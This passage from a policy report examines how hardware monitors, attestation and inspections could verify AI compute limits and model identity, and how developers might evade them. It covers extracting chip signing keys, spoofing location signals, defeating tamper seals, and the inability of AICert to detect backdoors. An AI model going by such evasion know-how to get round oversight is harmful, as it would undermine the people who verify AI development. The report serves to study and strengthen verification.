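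The tested model may not be the one that customers use. In an example from *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), an auditor correctly certifies that a model contains no copyrighted material, and the provider then deploys a different model. Schnabl and colleagues' remedy is to run the public service in a TEE as well. This TEE fetches the signed test result, loads only a model with a matching hash, and signs each answer together with the model's score. A customer who checks the signature then knows which model produced that answer, but learns nothing about the answers other people receive. The UK government is still asking for ways to verify that systems are running exactly the approved weights.

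Aguirre and Millet's own project, AICert, documents how a model was made by producing a signed record that links the hash of the weights to the hashes of the training code and data. So far it covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no outsider has audited it. The record cannot show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, because a hash identifies the data without showing whether it is harmless. Aguirre and Millet say the record can show this, but they concede later in the same article that AICert does not yet detect poisoned data.

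Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that the signing key belongs to a virtual trusted platform module (TPM), a software version of the security chip. A certificate for a physical TPM would not automatically cover the virtual one.

A signature from one machine also reveals nothing about machines that produce no signatures, so a developer could train a forbidden model on accelerators it never declared. Cloud companies' billing records could expose some of this work, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each company sees only its own customers and that the records leave out privately owned data centres. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

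### The price of freeing 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators with monitors that enforce a computing limit. Each accelerator is worth 30,000 dollars more to the developer without its monitor, and devising a way to remove the monitor costs 5 million dollars. These figures are only illustrative. If removing each monitor costs c dollars, the developer's profit is

10,000 × (30,000 − c) − 5,000,000

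| Protection | Cost of repeating the attack | Profit from freeing the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys, strong device | $50,000 per accelerator | −$205 million |
| Separate keys, weak device | $1,000 per accelerator | $285 million |
| One shared key that unlocks every accelerator | $50,000 once | About $295 million |

With separate keys, the attack breaks even if each repeat costs 29,500 dollars. The cost of devising the attack hardly matters for a fleet of this size. If that cost rose from 5 million dollars to 50 million, an attack that cost 1,000 dollars to repeat would still make a profit of 240 million dollars. At 1,000 dollars per repeat, the developer would recover the original 5 million dollars after freeing 173 accelerators.

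With a shared key, even the strong device provides almost no protection, because the developer has to break only one device. To deter the attack, extracting the key would have to cost about 300 million dollars, the value of the whole fleet. ENISA's scoring rules reflect this problem by giving no exploitation points in such cases.

Separate keys also require the verifier to track how much work each chip appears to be doing. Otherwise, the verifier could miss a developer who extracts one chip's signing key and uses it to sign reports for thousands of machines.

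A tamper response can make even a cheap attack unprofitable. Suppose each repeat of the attack costs 1,000 dollars and has a 50% chance of ruining the accelerator, which costs 30,000 dollars to replace. If a successful attack gains the developer 30,000 dollars, the expected gain and the expected replacement cost cancel out, so the developer loses 1,000 dollars per attempt on average. This protection disappears if the developer can practise on spares until the attack works reliably.

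The calculation assumes that the attacker wants a profit. Freeing the fleet at 50,000 dollars per accelerator would cost 505 million dollars in total, which a state might pay for military or political reasons.

### When one theft is enough

The payment industry can tolerate some successful attacks. A thief who extracts the key from one bank card gets access to one account, and the bank can block the card. The industry therefore aims only to limit fraud, and Visa once considered a terminal secure enough if attacking it would cost 25,000 dollars.

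Stolen model weights are different because the thief needs to succeed only once and the owner cannot cancel the copy. O'Gara and colleagues report that each leading developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its work. Suppose a thief values a set of weights at $100 million, and an attack costs $5 million to devise and $50,000 to carry out. The thief would get back about 20 times the outlay. The device that made freeing 10,000 accelerators unprofitable would therefore be far too weak to guard the weights, even though it would have the same certificate.

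A higher rating might not solve this, because the EU's scoring tables cap the points for time and equipment. An attack that costs a million euros can therefore get the same score as one that costs a hundred million.

Weights may need less protection than their value suggests, for two reasons. A thief may find it cheaper to bribe an employee or break in over the network, in which case a stronger chip adds little. Weights also lose value as better models appear, so delaying a theft for a long time may be almost as good as preventing it. But the first reason is weak when the thief is a borrower that already has the server in its own building.

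The damage from a stolen signing key is easier to limit. Once the evaluator discovers the theft, it can reject the key and repeat the tests, but this may be too late if a false score has already led to the release of a dangerous model.

A computing limit is even more forgiving, because a developer that wants to train a large model has to free many accelerators. Suppose inspectors open 100 of the 10,000 enclosures at random and can always recognise tampering. They have about an 83% chance of finding at least one tampered enclosure if the developer has freed 173 accelerators, the number at which the cheap attack breaks even, but only a 1% chance if the developer has opened a single enclosure to steal a key.

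## How could a claimed attack cost be tested by parties who distrust each other?

The calculation about freeing 10,000 accelerators used invented figures for the cost of an attack. To replace them with real ones, a developer and an evaluator would have to agree on who should test the hardware. The evaluator can't take the developer's word, because a developer that wanted to cheat would benefit from hardware that looked stronger than it was. The developer may not want the evaluator's experts to learn how to break a device that guards its model's weights.

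### The market price of a break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposes measuring a product's security by what people charge to break it. He defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the product.

Suppose a company offers 10,000 dollars for a working attack on a competitor's product, and someone sells it one. Breaking that product then costs at most 10,000 dollars, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price. For its own product, the company can offer a reward for each new flaw and repair the flaws until no more are reported. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter gives the example of RSA, an encryption company that offered up to 200,000 dollars to anyone who could break its keys.

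With a fixed reward, the company may pay far more than a flaw cost to find. Schechter would start low and raise the reward over time. If it rises by 1,000 dollars a day, a tester who can break the product for 20,000 dollars starts to profit after 20 days. If she waits past day 30, a rival who can break it for 30,000 dollars may claim the reward first. The company therefore pays between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars and learns roughly what a break costs.

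Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats this scheme as an auction and looks for ways participants could cheat. An engineer could plant a flaw and share the reward with an outsider who reports it. The vendor could refuse to pay, or could have an accomplice report a flaw the vendor already knew about, which would reset the reward to its starting value. Ozment proposes that a trusted third party check the attacks and hold the prize money. A developer and an evaluator who distrust each other would also need such a third party.

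Ozment also says that a product can safely protect information only if the information's total value, across every customer and installation, is no more than the unclaimed reward. Protecting weights that a thief values at 100 million dollars would therefore require a reward of at least 100 million dollars.

Schechter's method is harder to apply to hardware for two reasons. It establishes a minimum cost only if each flaw is repaired, but a chip's owner often can't repair it. The market price also includes the cost of devising the attack, whereas the profit from attacking a large fleet of chips depends mainly on the cost of repeating the attack on each one. Organisers could measure that repeat cost by publishing a working attack and offering a price for each key that someone extracts from a fresh device.

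### Prizes for breaking a real chip

In August 2024 the computer maker Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip), and offered 10,000 dollars to the first person to read a secret from its permanent memory. Nobody had claimed the prize after a month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company then received four valid attacks and paid 20,000 dollars for each.

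All four attacks required physical access. Two disturbed the chip's power supply. A third avoided the chip's voltage glitch detectors by using a laser system that the attacker had built on a limited budget. In the fourth, the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to read the memory directly, but its method recovered only the combined value of two neighbouring bits. A separate team hired by Raspberry Pi found a fifth attack, which used electromagnetic pulses.

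The company said it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults reliably, and how much laser attacks cost. It could not protect existing chips against two of the prize-winning attacks and expected to correct the flaws in a later version. The winners also published their methods and possible defences in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

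The first month's result alone would have been badly misleading. Marius Muench, one of the winners, described the challenge as a multi-month project, so a one-month prize of any size could have gone unclaimed. A prize can also be smaller than the cost of the work. Three months of skilled labour would cost about 60,000 euros at the 1,000 euros a day assumed earlier, but researchers also enter for the reputation and the fun.

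A second challenge began in July 2025, offering 20,000 dollars for extracting an AES key from the chip through side channels. The company extended the deadline to the end of the year, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025). After almost six months without a winner, it switched off one of the main defences, the random reordering of operations, and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). It also invited people to report partial leaks. Switching off a defence is a sensible way to learn more from an unclaimed prize, because it tests whether the remaining defence is enough by itself.

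### Attackers who would not claim the prize

A state that can break a chip has little reason to sell the attack for $20,000, or even for a million, because the sale would reveal the flaw to its rival and let the vendor fix it. Ozment points out more generally that a vendor won't hear about a flaw if the finder values using it more than the reward, or can sell it for more on the black market.

An unclaimed prize therefore gives a minimum cost only for people who would have claimed it. States may have lower costs because they already own the equipment and can obtain the design documents. But a claimed prize is good evidence about any attacker, because if a stranger can extract a key for 20,000 dollars, a state can too. Prizes are therefore much better at disproving a claim that a device is expensive to break than at confirming one.

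### Whose certificate counts?

The parties could ask a certification laboratory instead, but they would have to agree on one. China is not a member of the Common Criteria recognition agreement, and members generally recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2. That level tests resistance to attackers far weaker than an AI developer with its own laboratory.

Governments have good reasons to accept foreign certificates only at low levels. EAL2 evaluations mostly involve document checks and fairly simple tests, so two competent laboratories should reach similar results. At AVA_VAN.5, the result depends on the evaluators' skill and on unpublished attack methods. A government that accepted a foreign certificate at this level would have to trust that the laboratory had tried hard and reported everything it found.

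European countries accept one another's highest-level certificates for smartcards and for devices with security boxes, because their laboratories share attack lists and scoring rules. Rival states would find this hard to copy, because they would have to share attack methods that their intelligence services might be using.

Each side could instead have its own laboratory test the device. The evaluator's laboratory would be strongly motivated to look for ways the developer could cheat. But if it found a flaw that exposed the developer's weights, its government might prefer to keep quiet. The developer's laboratory would have a similar reason to hide a flaw that made cheating easier. If either side demonstrates a break in public, the other can repeat it and doesn't have to trust the laboratory that found it.

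### Open designs and the chips that arrive

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could come to trust the proposed flexHEG hardware. They doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough, because companies hurry to release new chips and usually plan for weaker attackers. They expect a patient, open process with expert review to do better. They name three open-source projects that could contribute: OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

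A published design can still contain a back door, a hidden way in that someone put there deliberately. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers from fixed constants, and whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the output. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers to justify every choice to participants who distrust them, which for the most suspicious states may mean designing the device together from the start. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because mathematical proofs of correctness work better for software and chip logic than for physical defences.

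The parties also need to know that the factory built the design they approved. They could pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the published layout. An H100 has some 80 billion transistors, or roughly 20 billion gates, so at the 30 cents a gate that Anderson reports for reverse engineering, the work would cost about 6 billion dollars. The real cost would be lower, because much of the circuit repeats and comparing a chip with a known layout is easier than starting without one. It is still a reason to put the security functions in a small separate chip. The inspectors should take their samples from machines already in use, since an owner could replace a genuine chip after delivery.

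### Two makers whose chips must agree

If rival blocs can't agree on one design, each could supply a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which everything passes through both processors, and which locks itself if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then not be enough to falsify a result. Other countries could also trust the device, provided they believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising security costs from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price need not make the idea impractical.

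The component that compares the outputs needs protection that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Another option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which gives each a motive to make them strong. The blocs would not make each other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

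Requiring the two processors to agree protects a result from forgery, but it doesn't protect a secret that both hold. The same is true of running one test on several makers' TEEs. Either bloc can also stop the device by making its own processor disagree.

### How well do seals work?

All of these arrangements depend on someone noticing when an owner has opened a device. The largest published tests of tamper-indicating seals come from Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne. In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report defeating all 94 seals they examined. Los Alamos reported that its attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes.

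Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, extends the work to 244 seals, from simple mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones. To defeat a seal, the attacker had to open it and then reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. The fastest attack on each seal gave these results:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
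| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |

The times are for one well-practised person using low-tech methods, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

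The evidence that the attacks would fool real inspectors is uneven. The team proved this in blind tests for only 7% of its 393 attacks, and informal tests supported another 7%. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the seal's users. The remaining 34% rest on the team's judgement. But a separate experiment suggests that inspectors are easy to fool. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that 71 tamper-detection experts examined packages, some of which a college student had opened with low-tech methods, and did no better than random guessing.

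These results matter for arms control, since 19% of the 244 seals play a role in nuclear safeguards. A sealed AI accelerator may not be equally weak, because its enclosure could contain a mesh, sensors and keys that it erases when it detects tampering. Johnston also thinks much better seals are possible. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Inspectors need training and practice with examples of tampered seals.

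Johnston's team also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspection, which gives the attacker time to repair it. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret and erases it when someone opens the container, so there is no damage to hide. Hardware security modules (HSMs) that erase their keys use the same principle. Similarly, for live monitoring, the team suggests a device that regularly sends a changing "all OK" code that only the inspector can predict, so blocking the signal looks like an alarm. Johnston and Warner acknowledge problems with battery life, false alarms and attackers who get past the sensors.

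### How many devices to inspect

If a fraction a of the devices have been altered and an inspector recognises an altered one with probability d, then n random inspections find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ

Suppose that 1% of a large fleet is altered. The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how good they are:

| Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
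|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters. Inspecting 300 devices gives almost the same probability whether the fleet has 10,000 devices or a million.

The 78% figure is correct only if each altered device has an independent chance of escaping notice. But an owner would probably use the same method on every device. If there is a 50% chance that the method fools the inspectors every time, the probability of finding anything is only about 48%, and more inspections of the same kind barely raise it. Using different inspection methods would help more.

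False alarms are another problem. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of untouched devices, 300 inspections of such devices would produce about three false alarms, and an owner could dismiss a genuine finding as another false alarm. The parties would need to agree in advance on a more thorough examination for any device the inspectors suspect.

The selection must also be random, and neither side should control it. Each side can choose a secret random number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are public, the sides reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which devices to inspect. If either number is truly random, so is the sum. The parties would have to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a violation.

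### The dispute over built-in controls

Supporters of verifiable agreements see hardware controls as a way for states to cooperate without trusting each other. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the controls to achieve this alone. They want an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chips, factories and data centres. They also expect intelligence agencies to look for and report violations, as those agencies do for nuclear weapons.

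Chip makers object that a control can itself be a security weakness. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose controls that might deter foreign customers, but its security argument doesn't depend on that motive.

Governments that import chips have a related fear that the chips contain back doors. Days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Such a denial is hard to check, for the same reasons that an evaluator can't check a developer's claims.

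These objections are strongest against remote off-switches, because one stolen signing key or hidden flaw could let an attacker stop a very large number of chips. They are weaker against a monitor that only signs reports, since it has no shutdown command for an outsider to misuse. The extra firmware may still contain flaws, and the reports may reveal more about the owner's work than the owner agreed to disclose.

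### Where the US legislation stands

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

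A US bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

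The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that tracking would still work if an owner tried to spoof it.

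The draft allows several ways to verify a chip's location, including inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. The signals would be the strictest option. If they rely on a signing key inside the chip, anyone who extracts the key could send them from a permitted country while the chip runs somewhere else. The location report could then be trusted only if extracting a key would cost more than an attacker would spend.

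Inspections avoid that problem, but the committee's version calls only for "periodic" ones. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a predictable visit, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the sampling arithmetic supports the objection, because the arithmetic holds only if the owner can't prepare the devices inspectors will see. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

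The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay for information instead of attacks. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines their information leads to and would be protected against retaliation. The bill still needed House approval. It covers illegal exports, but a similar reward could help enforce an agreement on AI safety checks, since altering thousands of accelerators would involve many people who could claim it.
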